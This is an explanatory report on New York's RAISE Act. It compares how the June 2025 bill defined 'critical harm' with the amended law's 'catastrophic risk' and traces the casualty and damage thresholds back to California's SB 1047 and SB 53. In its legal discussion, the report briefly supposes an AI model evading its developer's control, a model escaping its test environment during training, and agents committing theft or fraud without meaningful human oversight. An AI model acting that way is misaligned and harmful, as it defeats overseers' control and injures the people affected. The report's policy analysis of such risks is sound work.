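# New York's RAISE Act: how its definition of critical harm changed between passage in June 2025 and its amendments

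## What is the RAISE Act, and why does it define catastrophic harm?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish plans for preventing disasters and to tell the state when something has gone seriously wrong. Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, both Democrats, sponsored it. In a June 2025 statement that appears in eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, Gounardes presented it as a safeguard that would keep people from using the biggest developers' models to injure others while leaving room for innovation.

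The RAISE Act has two versions. The legislature passed the first (the June bill) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers then rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewritten text (the amended law), which repealed and replaced the earlier article of the state's General Business Law. Each version defines the kind of disaster it covers. The June bill used the term "critical harm", while the amended law uses "catastrophic risk", a term New York took from California along with its definition.

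The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has been penalized for breaking it. The state has begun preparing to enforce it. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported in September that the new oversight office, DIGIT, had its first full-time employee. The office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations. California and Illinois have enacted broadly similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

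### Which companies the act covers

The act covers developers that meet its criteria for models and company finances, and neither version names a company. When the June bill passed, ASIS International's *New York's RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* listed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers it would cover. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must now register.

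In both versions a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster of machines that performed 10^20 operations every second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that total, and longer in practice because large clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum. The amended law (New York State Senate, 2026) adds that the model must be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data and designed it for general use, and that it can be adapted to many different tasks. A model that could only forecast the weather would therefore not qualify, however large it was. Computing that a developer uses for later rounds of training also counts towards the total.

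A threshold of this kind is convenient because a developer can calculate the figure before the model exists, but it measures size, which is only a proxy for danger. California's legislators put the same threshold in their own law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

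The two versions of the RAISE Act use different financial criteria. The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a frontier model only if the computing for its final training run also cost more than 100 million dollars at average US cloud prices. Salaries, data and abandoned experiments did not count. The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than five million dollars. Its duties fell on a "large developer", a company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing for such models. The spending condition made no difference to a company with a full-size frontier model, which had already spent that much, but it exempted a company that had only distilled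 somebody else's model for, say, six million dollars.

The amended law drops the cost test and the distillation clause, and sorts companies into two classes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, while only the large ones must also write and follow a full safety framework and register with the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out this split. The revenue threshold applies only to the framework and registration duties, although Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law covers companies with more than $500 million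 in revenue.

The revenue test also comes from California, where legislators were worried about startups. An earlier version of the California bill set the figure at 100 million dollars, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said was meant to avoid overburdening smaller companies. The effect in New York depends on the company. A startup with 40 million dollars of revenue that raises money from investors and spends 150 million on one training run would have had every duty under the June bill, but has only the light ones under the amended law. The June bill would not have covered a company with two billion dollars of revenue that trains a model of the same size for 80 million because computing has become cheaper, but the amended law applies to it in full. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the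 change as a narrowing of the class of large developers, which is accurate for the startup but not for the richer company.

Both versions of the act apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a California company that offers its model to New Yorkers meets this condition. Universities are exempt for academic research, and the amended law also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium.

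### What the definition of severe harm does

A general-purpose AI model can cause harm in many ways, from giving a wrong answer about a medicine to writing a convincing fraudulent email. The RAISE Act leaves nearly all of these harms to other laws and covers only a narrow set of extreme cases, which it specifies by defining catastrophic harm.

The definition mostly affects what developers must do before anyone is hurt. The June bill required a large developer to write a protocol for reducing the risk of critical harm, test whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and withhold the model if it did. Under the amended law, a large frontier developer must assess and manage catastrophic risks and publish an account of how it does so. Reporting also depends on the definition, since some events are reportable merely because they reveal a greater danger of catastrophe. Changing a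 few words in the definition therefore changes what a company's safety staff have to look for. Neither version gives victims a right to sue under the act, which the state enforces.

A harm must meet three conditions to count. It must reach the severity threshold, which is a number of casualties or a sum of money. The model must be involved in a specified way, called the pathway, such as by helping with a biological weapon. The model, or the developer's handling of it, must also have contributed enough to the result, a condition called the causal link.

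Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses, nurses approve each dose, and an error in the model leads to 150 deaths. The toll exceeds the casualty threshold in both versions, but the deaths fall outside both definitions because they involved neither of the qualifying pathways, a weapon or a model acting on its own. Or suppose a group releases a pathogen that kills 150 people, having used a model only to correct the grammar in its emails. This case involves a weapon, but the model contributed far too little to establish the causal link. Legislators can tighten or loosen a definition by changing the casualty threshold, the pathways or the causal link, and a law with a low threshold and few pathways may well cover fewer events than one with a high threshold and broad pathways.

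### SB 1047 and SB 53

Two California bills influenced New York's. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It had the same 10^26 compute and $100 million cost thresholds that the June bill later used, and it also used the term "critical harm" for outcomes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care against such harm, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The State Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, Fortune (2024) reported, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

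Newsom then ordered an expert report, which Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, noted had called for transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener's next attempt was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it has no annual outside audit, no general ban on releasing a dangerous model and no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

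### How a governor can sign one text and get another

By Andrews's account, New York's governor has ten days to act on a bill after asking the legislature for it, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. A bill still unsigned at the end of the year fails, and Hochul used almost all the time she had to act on the RAISE Act.

The delay leaves room for a chapter amendment, a procedure that MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. A governor who dislikes parts of a bill negotiates changes with its sponsors and the legislative leaders. She then signs the bill as passed, and the legislature takes up a separate bill with the agreed changes. These can be small corrections or, as with the RAISE Act, a replacement of nearly the whole text. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul made her approval conditional on the legislature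 formally passing the agreed amendments. Since she signs first, she depends on lawmakers to pass them. They introduced the amending bill in early January 2026.

For some months, the enacted text differed from the text everyone expected. The sponsors' announcement on the day of signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described a new oversight office and fines of three million dollars for repeat violations. The bill that Hochul signed that day created no such office and allowed fines of up to thirty million. Much of what the press wrote about the RAISE Act in December 2025 therefore describes the amended law. The June bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 2027 eight days later. Read literally, the June text was in force for about a week, although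 the governor and the sponsors had long since agreed to replace it.

### The two definitions side by side

In plain words, and without the exceptions that each version attaches, the definitions run as follows.

| | Critical harm (June bill) | Catastrophic risk (amended law) |
|---|---|---|
| What the term names | The disaster itself | A foreseeable and material risk of a disaster |
| Amount of harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damages | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident |
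| Pathway | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or a model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Causal link | The developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would materially contribute to the harm |

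The amendments cut the casualty threshold by about half, which alone would make the law stricter, but the single-incident requirement and the short list of crimes make it less strict. The amendments also add a pathway that the June bill did not list, a model's escape from control.

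## What counted as "critical harm" in the bill passed in June 2025?

Section 1420(7) of the June bill defines critical harm in one long sentence and a shorter paragraph on harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. The sentence sets the amount of harm, ties it to something the developer did, and lists two pathways. The wording is the same in S6953-B, which the New York State Senate passed, and in the Assembly's matching print, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces.

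### The amount of harm

The casualty half of the severity threshold is "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people". The natural reading combines deaths and serious injuries, so three deaths and ninety-seven serious injuries count the same as a hundred deaths. People who discussed the bill often left out the injuries. Bores, its Assembly sponsor, mentioned only a hundred deaths in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from before the June amendments. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* mistakenly gives the figure as 100 million people.

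The bill does not define "serious injury", and two other New York statutes define similar terms quite differently. The Penal Law, the state's main criminal code, defines "serious physical injury" as one that creates a substantial risk of death or leaves lasting disfigurement or impairment. The Insurance Law, which governs claims after car accidents, counts any fracture as a "serious injury". If an explosion killed 20 people and broke the bones of 90 others, the total would be 110 under the Insurance Law and perhaps far fewer than 100 under the Penal Law. The Penal Law seems the better guide because the same subdivision of the bill refers to it a few lines later, but the Insurance Law uses the bill's exact phrase.

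The financial threshold is "at least one billion dollars of damages to rights in money or property". Harm can meet either this threshold or the casualty threshold, but the two can't be combined, so an attack that killed 60 people and destroyed $900 million worth of buildings would meet neither. Stolen deposits and wrecked buildings clearly count toward the total. Costs that are harder to describe as damage to somebody's rights, such as a city's bill for extra policing or the loss of wild fish in a river, are doubtful.

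Lost share value is the most important of these doubtful cases, because a large company's shares can fall by billions of dollars in a day. Suppose a model shuts down a payments company for a week, which leads to 300 million dollars in repairs and refunds and a four billion dollar fall in the value of the company's shares. A developer could argue that only the 300 million counts as damage to anyone's rights, because the shareholders still own the same shares, with the same votes and dividends. The attorney general could answer that a share is property and that a fall in its price is the ordinary measure of damage to it. The bill has no rule that settles this.

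The definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model ran a fraud for a year and took $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, it would have caused $1.2 billion of damage, and nothing in the definition prevents the state from adding up the losses. The definition also sets no time limit and does not require the victims to be New Yorkers. The main limit on combining losses is that the harm must result from a developer's handling of "a frontier model". The singular suggests that losses from two unrelated models do not combine.

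### The developer's part in it

A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must also have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, so the model's output alone is not enough. "Use" covers a developer that runs the model for its own purposes. "Storage" matters mainly for theft. If a company guards its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) so badly that criminals copy them, its storage of the model could count as having enabled the harm the criminals then do. "Release" covers both sale to customers and free publication of the weights for download.

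"Materially enabled" makes the definition much wider than "caused" would. A company that sells access to a chatbot does not cause a poisoning in the everyday sense, but the chatbot may have supplied a step the poisoner could not have managed otherwise. "Materially" excludes trivial help, but the bill has no test for how much help is enough, so a court would have to decide.

### The weapons pathway

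One way a harm can qualify is through "the creation or use of" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. People may do nearly all the work, so long as the developer's model materially enabled the harm. The clause covers creation as well as use, so it would include a case where a group accidentally poisoned a neighborhood while making a nerve agent. If the police seized the agent before it hurt anyone, no critical harm would have occurred, although the episode might still show that the model was dangerous. Guns and conventional explosives do not count under this pathway, however many people they kill.

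The June bill has no exception for publicly available information. A developer whose model had only repeated a textbook would have to argue that this did not materially enable an attack.

The day before the bill passed, City Journal (2025) objected to the whole weapons pathway, arguing that the real risk lies in access to dangerous precursor materials, not in AI systems. Materials are an obstacle to building such a weapon, but so is knowing what to do with them, and a model can help with that. The expert report on AI policy that Newsom had commissioned in California came out the same month. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, it found that evidence of models adding to weapons risks from novices had grown since its March draft. If City Journal were right, no model would ever materially enable an attack and the pathway would never apply, though companies would still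 have to pay to test for it.

### The automated-crime pathway

The other pathway covers an AI model that acts "with no meaningful human intervention" and whose conduct would be a crime if a human did it. Bores called this automated crime. Both conditions must be met, so the summary in *RTFB*, Zvi's blog post in support of the bill, is too broad. It describes the requirement as an act that is autonomous, or involves one of the listed weapons, or is a crime. The definition doesn't cover an ordinary bombing that a person plans with a model's help, if the person makes the decisions. It also doesn't cover a billion dollars of damage that a model causes by itself, if its conduct wouldn't be criminal in a person.

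The clause refers to "an artificial intelligence model", not a frontier model. The model that commits the crime could therefore be a small one, if the developer's frontier model materially enabled the crime, for example by writing the smaller model's code.

The bill includes any crime "specified in the penal law" that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and also soliciting or aiding such a crime. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reads this as a reference to New York's own criminal code, which matches the way the state's statutes refer to one another. The code covers murder, assault, arson, larceny, fraud, forgery, computer tampering and many other crimes. Some serious offenses are in other statutes. New York's main securities-fraud law, the Martin Act, is part of the General Business Law, so if a model manipulated the stock market,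 the attorney general would have to fit that conduct under one of the Penal Law's general fraud offenses.

The clause refers to gross negligence, which is not one of the four mental states defined in section 15.05 of the Penal Law: intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. The nearest equivalent is criminal negligence, which means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk when the failure is a "gross deviation" from a reasonable person's care. A court would probably treat the two as the same, since otherwise the term would have no effect. The mismatch most likely comes from California's SB 1047, which had a nearly identical clause, and that state's Penal Code does use the term gross negligence, for instance in its rules on vehicular manslaughter.

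The bill's list of mental states omits knowledge. Under the Penal Law, unauthorized use of a computer requires only that a person knowingly use a machine without permission, so on a strict reading a model that did only that would fall outside the pathway. Computer tampering would be covered because it requires intentionally altering or destroying data. The gap probably matters little in practice, because an intrusion that costs a billion dollars will nearly always involve tampering or theft.

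Negligence has a larger effect on what the definition covers. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, told Bores that a hundred deaths was not a high threshold, since about a hundred people die on American roads every day. Bores replied that the figure applied only to deaths from a major weapon or from something already criminal, and that the bill was not about accidents. The bill's text does not fully support this. Reckless killing and criminally negligent homicide are both crimes under the Penal Law, and people ordinarily call many such deaths accidents. If a model running a chemical plant unsupervised failed to respond to alarms that any competent operator would have acted on, a hundred resulting deaths could well count as critical harm.

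Sources also disagreed about whether the bill covered cyberattacks. Bores said in the same interview that it did not require companies to take account of cyber risk, adding that perhaps "that ship has sailed". But Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) listed cyberattacks first among the threats for which developers would be liable. Each is partly right, because the definition covers only some cyberattacks. Neither pathway covers an attack by a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant, however large the damage. The definition does cover a model that breaks into a bank's systems and empties its accounts without human help, because that would be larceny and computer tampering if a person did it.

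One difficulty with the wording is whether an instruction counts as intervention. If a user tells an agent (a model that can take actions by itself) to steal as much money as it can and then leaves it alone for a month, the theft is automated in the ordinary sense, but the developer could say that the user's order was a meaningful human intervention. The phrase "automated crime" suggests that the sponsors meant to include this case, but the bill does not define "meaningful human intervention".

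The other difficulty is that crimes depend on states of mind, which a model may not have. A commenter on Zvi's post thought the clause was meant to stop people from escaping responsibility by acting through an AI that cannot form an intention. The words "if committed by a human" avoid the question of whether a model can intend anything, but a court would still have to decide what state of mind the imagined human had. The same transfer of money is theft if a person makes it on purpose and a mistake if they misread an account number. To decide between the two, a court would have to look at evidence such as the model's logs and its behavior before and after the transfer.

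### Harm that another person inflicts

Most weapons cases involve a person between the model and the victims, and the closing paragraph of section 1420(7) covers them. Harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicts does not count as the result of the developer's activities, and so is not a critical harm, unless three conditions are met: the activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm; the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities; and better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

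A cult that has failed for a year to make a nerve agent might solve the problem with a company's chatbot and kill 120 commuters. The chatbot's answers would be a substantial factor if they supplied the missing step, but probably not if the cult was already about to succeed. Foreseeability would depend on what the company knew or should have known. If its own tests had shown the model giving this sort of help, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. The prevention part of the test would depend on whether a filter or a change in training would have blocked the answers at a reasonable cost. It would not be met if the cult could have got around every known safeguard.

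The words "probable consequence" could be hard to satisfy. If "probable" means more likely than not, the test would exclude almost every attack, because very few users of any chatbot want to commit mass murder. Courts in injury cases usually read the phrase more loosely, to mean a result that follows naturally from the conduct, but the state would have to persuade a judge to adopt that reading.

Section 1422 of the June bill separately preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm.

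### What changed between March and June

Bores introduced the first version in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced a Senate version with the same definition on 27 March. Both already had the severity threshold and the two pathways, in the same order as the final version. Plural's *S 6953* dates the final version to 9 June, three days before both chambers passed the bill. By then, lawmakers had made three changes to the definition, each of which narrowed it or at least gave developers a new argument.

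| | First print (March 2025) | Final print (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's conduct | Creation, use, storage or release of a model | Use, storage or release |
| Autonomy | Model acts with "limited" human intervention | Model acts with "no meaningful" human intervention |
| Harm by another person | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Developer's activities were a substantial factor, and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable |

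The deletion of "creation" matters for harm that occurs before a model is finished, for instance if a model in training escaped its test environment and damaged other companies' systems. A developer could argue that the deletion shows legislators meant to exclude such cases. The state could reply that the bill defines "deploy" as using a model except for training or evaluating it, and that this exception would be pointless unless training and evaluation were kinds of use.

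The new wording on autonomy affects crimes that a person monitors but does not direct. If an agent runs a fraud for a month while its owner glances at a dashboard once a week, human intervention is certainly limited, but it is debatable whether there was no meaningful intervention.

The largest change was to the intervening-human test. In the New York State Senate's online copy of the March text, it was enough that the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". A model that cut the work of building a biological weapon from five years to two would have met that standard, even if the developer could not have foreseen the harm or done anything about it. In the final print, the test depended on how much the model had helped, whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, and whether it could have done something about it.

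The amendments also removed uses of the definition elsewhere in the bill. The first print protected employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, and it required an annual outside audit. The final print has neither provision, though Bores had described both as core parts of the bill in the podcast interview. In late June, according to Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), he was explaining how the measure had been curtailed. Another amendment extended the definition's use by making any known critical harm a safety incident in itself. The first print had covered only four listed kinds of event that pointed to a greater risk of critical harm.

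Some of the public comment in June therefore concerned wording that lawmakers had already replaced. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) is dated 9 June, the day the final print appeared, but addresses the intermediate A print.

### Supporters and critics in 2025

Trade groups focused on misuse by third parties. A letter to legislative leaders, published as R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that a developer cannot foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model and compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. The letter addressed an earlier version of the bill, with the audits and the looser causal test. Its argument had some force against that version but has much less against the final one, which excludes conduct that a developer could not reasonably have foreseen.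 The comparison with cars was weak for both versions because the definition never covered harm as small as an ordinary road accident.

The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, objected on 10 June to the foreseeability and prevention requirements themselves, calling them "untested concepts" that would leave companies unsure of their responsibilities. This is mostly wrong as a description of the law. New York's highest court used the ideas of substantial cause and foreseeable intervention in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), in which a driver had a seizure, crashed into a poorly guarded roadside excavation and left a worker badly burned. The court upheld the verdict against the contractor because a car entering the site was foreseeable. Bores likewise defended the bill's reliance on reasonableness as a long-established legal standard. The Alliance was partly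 right, though, because no court had applied these concepts to somebody who asked a model for help with a weapon.

The Alliance's more serious worry was about models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own chatbot can monitor users and cut them off, while a company that has published its weights can do neither, and users can strip out the safeguards. The Alliance predicted a de facto ban on large open models. Bores answered a similar challenge from Labenz by saying that the bill did not favor open or closed release. Bores argued that almost everybody accepts that some capabilities, such as the ability to produce powerful biological weapons, should not be public, and that the bill only required companies to say where they drew the line. Bores added that lawmakers could amend the act if it began to shut down open development. The reply does not settle how the prevention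 requirement applies after publication. A court would presumably ask what the company could have done beforehand, but the text does not make clear whether declining to publish the weights counts as a "safety protocol".

Unlike the trade groups, Zvi concluded that any company that met all the conditions (the causal wording, the intervening-human test and the threshold) must have made a serious mistake. This is convincing for the weapons pathway, where the three-part test nearly always applies and includes preventability. It is less convincing for automated crime, because the three-part test does not apply when no human intervenes, so a developer could cause a critical harm without overlooking any reasonable precaution. The bill's other provisions reduce this problem, since its main duties concern unreasonable risk and appropriate safeguards, and its fines are for breaching those duties.

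The best-known criticism came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a company that had generally supported regulation. In a thread on X after the bill passed, quoted by Reason Foundation, Clark called it "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions" and said this made it hard to know how to comply. Transformer reported that Clark also called the bill a real risk to smaller companies. The definition Clark criticized by name was that of a safety incident, not critical harm. Clark thought it would lead to needless reports under a 72-hour deadline.

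Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than 100 million dollars on computing, that the first report could be short, and that courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations. That answered the point about small companies better than the point about definitions. He had already given Labenz a fuller answer on safety incidents: an event matters only if it increases the risk of critical harm, so an employee who forgets to log out has nothing to report, whereas China stealing a model would be different. The reporting duty is therefore only as clear as the definition of critical harm. That definition is fairly clear for weapons, but Clark's complaint was fair for automated crime, because a company's safety staff would have had to consider every Penal Law offense that a model might commit by itself and that would cause a billion dollars in damage, with no settled meaning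 for "meaningful" intervention.

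## Where did the hundred-person and billion-dollar figures come from?

California's SB 1047 included a dollar threshold in its definition of critical harm but no number of casualties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted if it led to "mass casualties". A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a serious or violent felony that a model committed by itself, counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A catch-all clause covered other grave harms of similar severity. Legislators later reworded the cyberattack and felony clauses, but the text that reached Newsom kept mass casualties, the $500 million threshold and the catch-all.

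SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", and the term has no settled size, so a developer could not have told from the bill whether an attack with twenty victims would count. Emergency planners call an event a mass-casualty incident when it produces more patients than local services can treat, so a bus crash may qualify in a rural county. A 2012 federal statute that lets federal agents help local police defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. Committee staff wrote that the bill would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases", a phrase that shows the intention but sets no number.

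SB 1047's $500 million threshold also had a smaller role than New York's billion would have, because SB 1047 counted the harm from a weapon only by its casualties. If a radiological bomb had contaminated a city center and cost two billion dollars to clean up, but seriously hurt only a handful of people, the state would have had to rely on the bill's catch-all provision.

### The same figures in two states

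New York's June bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people, doubled the damage threshold to $1 billion, and applied both to every pathway. The contaminated city center would therefore have qualified on the cost of the damage alone. The bill had no catch-all category for other harms. Both figures were already in its first print, dated 5 March 2025.

The figures had appeared in California six days earlier. SB 53 began in January 2025 as only a statement that the legislature intended to regulate frontier models. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the first amendment to 27 February. That version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), defined a "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model would lead to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 100 people, or to more than a billion dollars "in damage to rights in money or property".

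New York's bill has almost the same phrase about rights in money or property as California's. The phrase is unusual enough that two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently, so the bills very probably share a source. The dates don't settle which state had the figures first, because legislators and advocacy groups often share drafts for months before anyone introduces a bill. The thresholds also differed slightly. A disaster with exactly 100 victims would have met New York's threshold of "one hundred or more" but not California's "more than 100".

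The figures served different purposes in the two bills. Until July, SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill, and its definition helped determine which warnings employees could give the authorities without fear of retaliation. A high threshold there was bad for employees, who might lose protection if they reported a danger that threatened only sixty people. In New York's bill, the same figures governed what a company had to test for and when it had to withhold a model, so a high threshold favored the company.

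The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none on 28 May, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June. Both bills used the hundred-person and billion-dollar figures. On 8 July, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill for large developers, changing the term from critical risk to catastrophic risk but keeping both figures. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) compared that version with New York's and found differences in the cost test and the reporting deadline. It also quoted Wiener calling the new language "a working draft" that would change over the next few weeks.

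### California's move to fifty

California halved its casualty figure nine days later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July. Its staff analysis for that day, *SB 53* (2025), includes the amendments that Wiener had agreed to, which replace "100" with "50" in the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee approved the bill with those amendments, and the version printed on 17 July sets the threshold at "more than 50 people". New York's legislature had passed its bill exactly five weeks earlier.

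SB 53's casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 after early July but before the 2 September amendments, though a reader relying on the Assembly's later summaries could easily date the change to late August. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 17 July version for a hearing on 20 August, gives neither the casualty threshold nor the damage threshold. The floor analysis of the 2 September version, *SB 53* (2025), describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". It leaves out serious injuries, although the bill counted them throughout.

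| Date | Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million, but not for weapons |
| 27 February 2025 | SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| 5 March 2025 | June bill, first print | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| 12 June 2025 | June bill, as passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
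| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| 17 July 2025 | SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 | More than 50, in a single incident | More than $1 billion, in a single incident |

The billion dollars stayed in every version of SB 53 from February on, but later amendments made it harder to reach. In the July versions the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so the losses from a year-long fraud could be added together as one scheme. The 5 September amendments deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". Between the July and September hearings, legislators also excluded falls in the value of shares, whereas New York's June bill had left open whether those counted. The deletion also affects the casualty figure, since a series of poisonings that killed sixty people over several months might be one course of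 conduct without being one incident. The September text therefore requires fewer victims than the February one but gives the state less room to add them up across incidents.

### The reasons legislators gave

In the July analysis, staff defended the hundred-person figure in the 8 July version, writing that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". Thirteen pages later, the same analysis includes the amendment that lowered the figure to fifty.

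Staff explained most of the other July amendments in some detail. They said companies would have to report imminent dangers within 24 hours because the police can respond to a developing bioweapon in ways that the attorney general can't. Annual audits would stop companies from assessing their own work, and waiting until 2030 to require them would give the young auditing industry time to grow. But staff did not explain the move to fifty, except to say generally that the amendments "tighten and strengthen" the bill to increase accountability and public trust.

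In the same analysis, staff compared SB 53 with New York's bill and reported that the two defined the risks they covered in similar ways. They did not mention that the amendments would create a difference in the number of victims each required. Their comparison was also somewhat out of date. They linked to the intermediate A print of the New York bill and called outside audits perhaps the most significant difference, although New York's lawmakers had removed the audits before passing the bill.

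The later documents don't explain the move to fifty. For a second hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), with a long list of ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. That change is not on the list, but this means little, because the list covers only changes made after the July vote and a lower casualty figure widens a bill. The hearing left little time for such questions. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limiting testimony to two witnesses per side, with two minutes each.

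The record shows when California lowered the figure to fifty and through which committee, but the staff who explained the neighboring amendments did not explain this one. The July amendments mostly made the bill tougher, adding audits, faster reports of imminent dangers and a duty to disclose when a model crossed a danger threshold, and the lower casualty figure may have had the same purpose. It may instead have been part of a bargain, because the same amendments exempted companies with less than $100 million of revenue and cut the list of crimes a model might commit from any serious or violent felony to murder, assault, extortion and theft. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the concessions to industry mostly came later, in September, and they left the figure at fifty.

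Industry does not seem to have contested either figure. In a letter reproduced in the floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said it lacked "clear and objective thresholds". It objected to the wording on likelihood and the inclusion of models that evade human control, but not to the number of victims or the billion dollars, which are the clearest and most objective parts of the definition. The group also criticized a $100 million test based on computing costs, which SB 53 no longer contained by July, so it was partly responding to an older version of the bill. In their letter supporting the bill, the Secure AI Project and a coalition of advocacy groups defended its duties one by one but gave no argument for either figure.

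One reason for this lack of interest may be that the number makes little difference to the tests a company runs. To assess the risk of a biological weapon, a developer checks whether its model gives useful help to somebody with little training. The result can show that the model shortens the work or supplies a missing step, but not whether an attack would kill sixty people or a hundred and twenty. The casualty figure matters more after a disaster, when the victims can be counted.

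In his podcast interview reply to Labenz, Bores defended the narrowness of the definition as a whole but did not explain why the threshold should be a hundred people rather than fifty or five hundred.

### Whether the figures rest on evidence

The fullest defense of the definition in the California documents concerns what the model does rather than how many people get hurt. The expert group that Newsom appointed had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Committee staff presented the definition of catastrophic risk as a response to that advice. They wrote that a search engine might point somebody to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide the person through making a new one. This is a sensible argument for listing weapons and cyberattacks as pathways,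 but it doesn't support any particular figure, because a model adds the same marginal help whether the attack kills forty people or four hundred.

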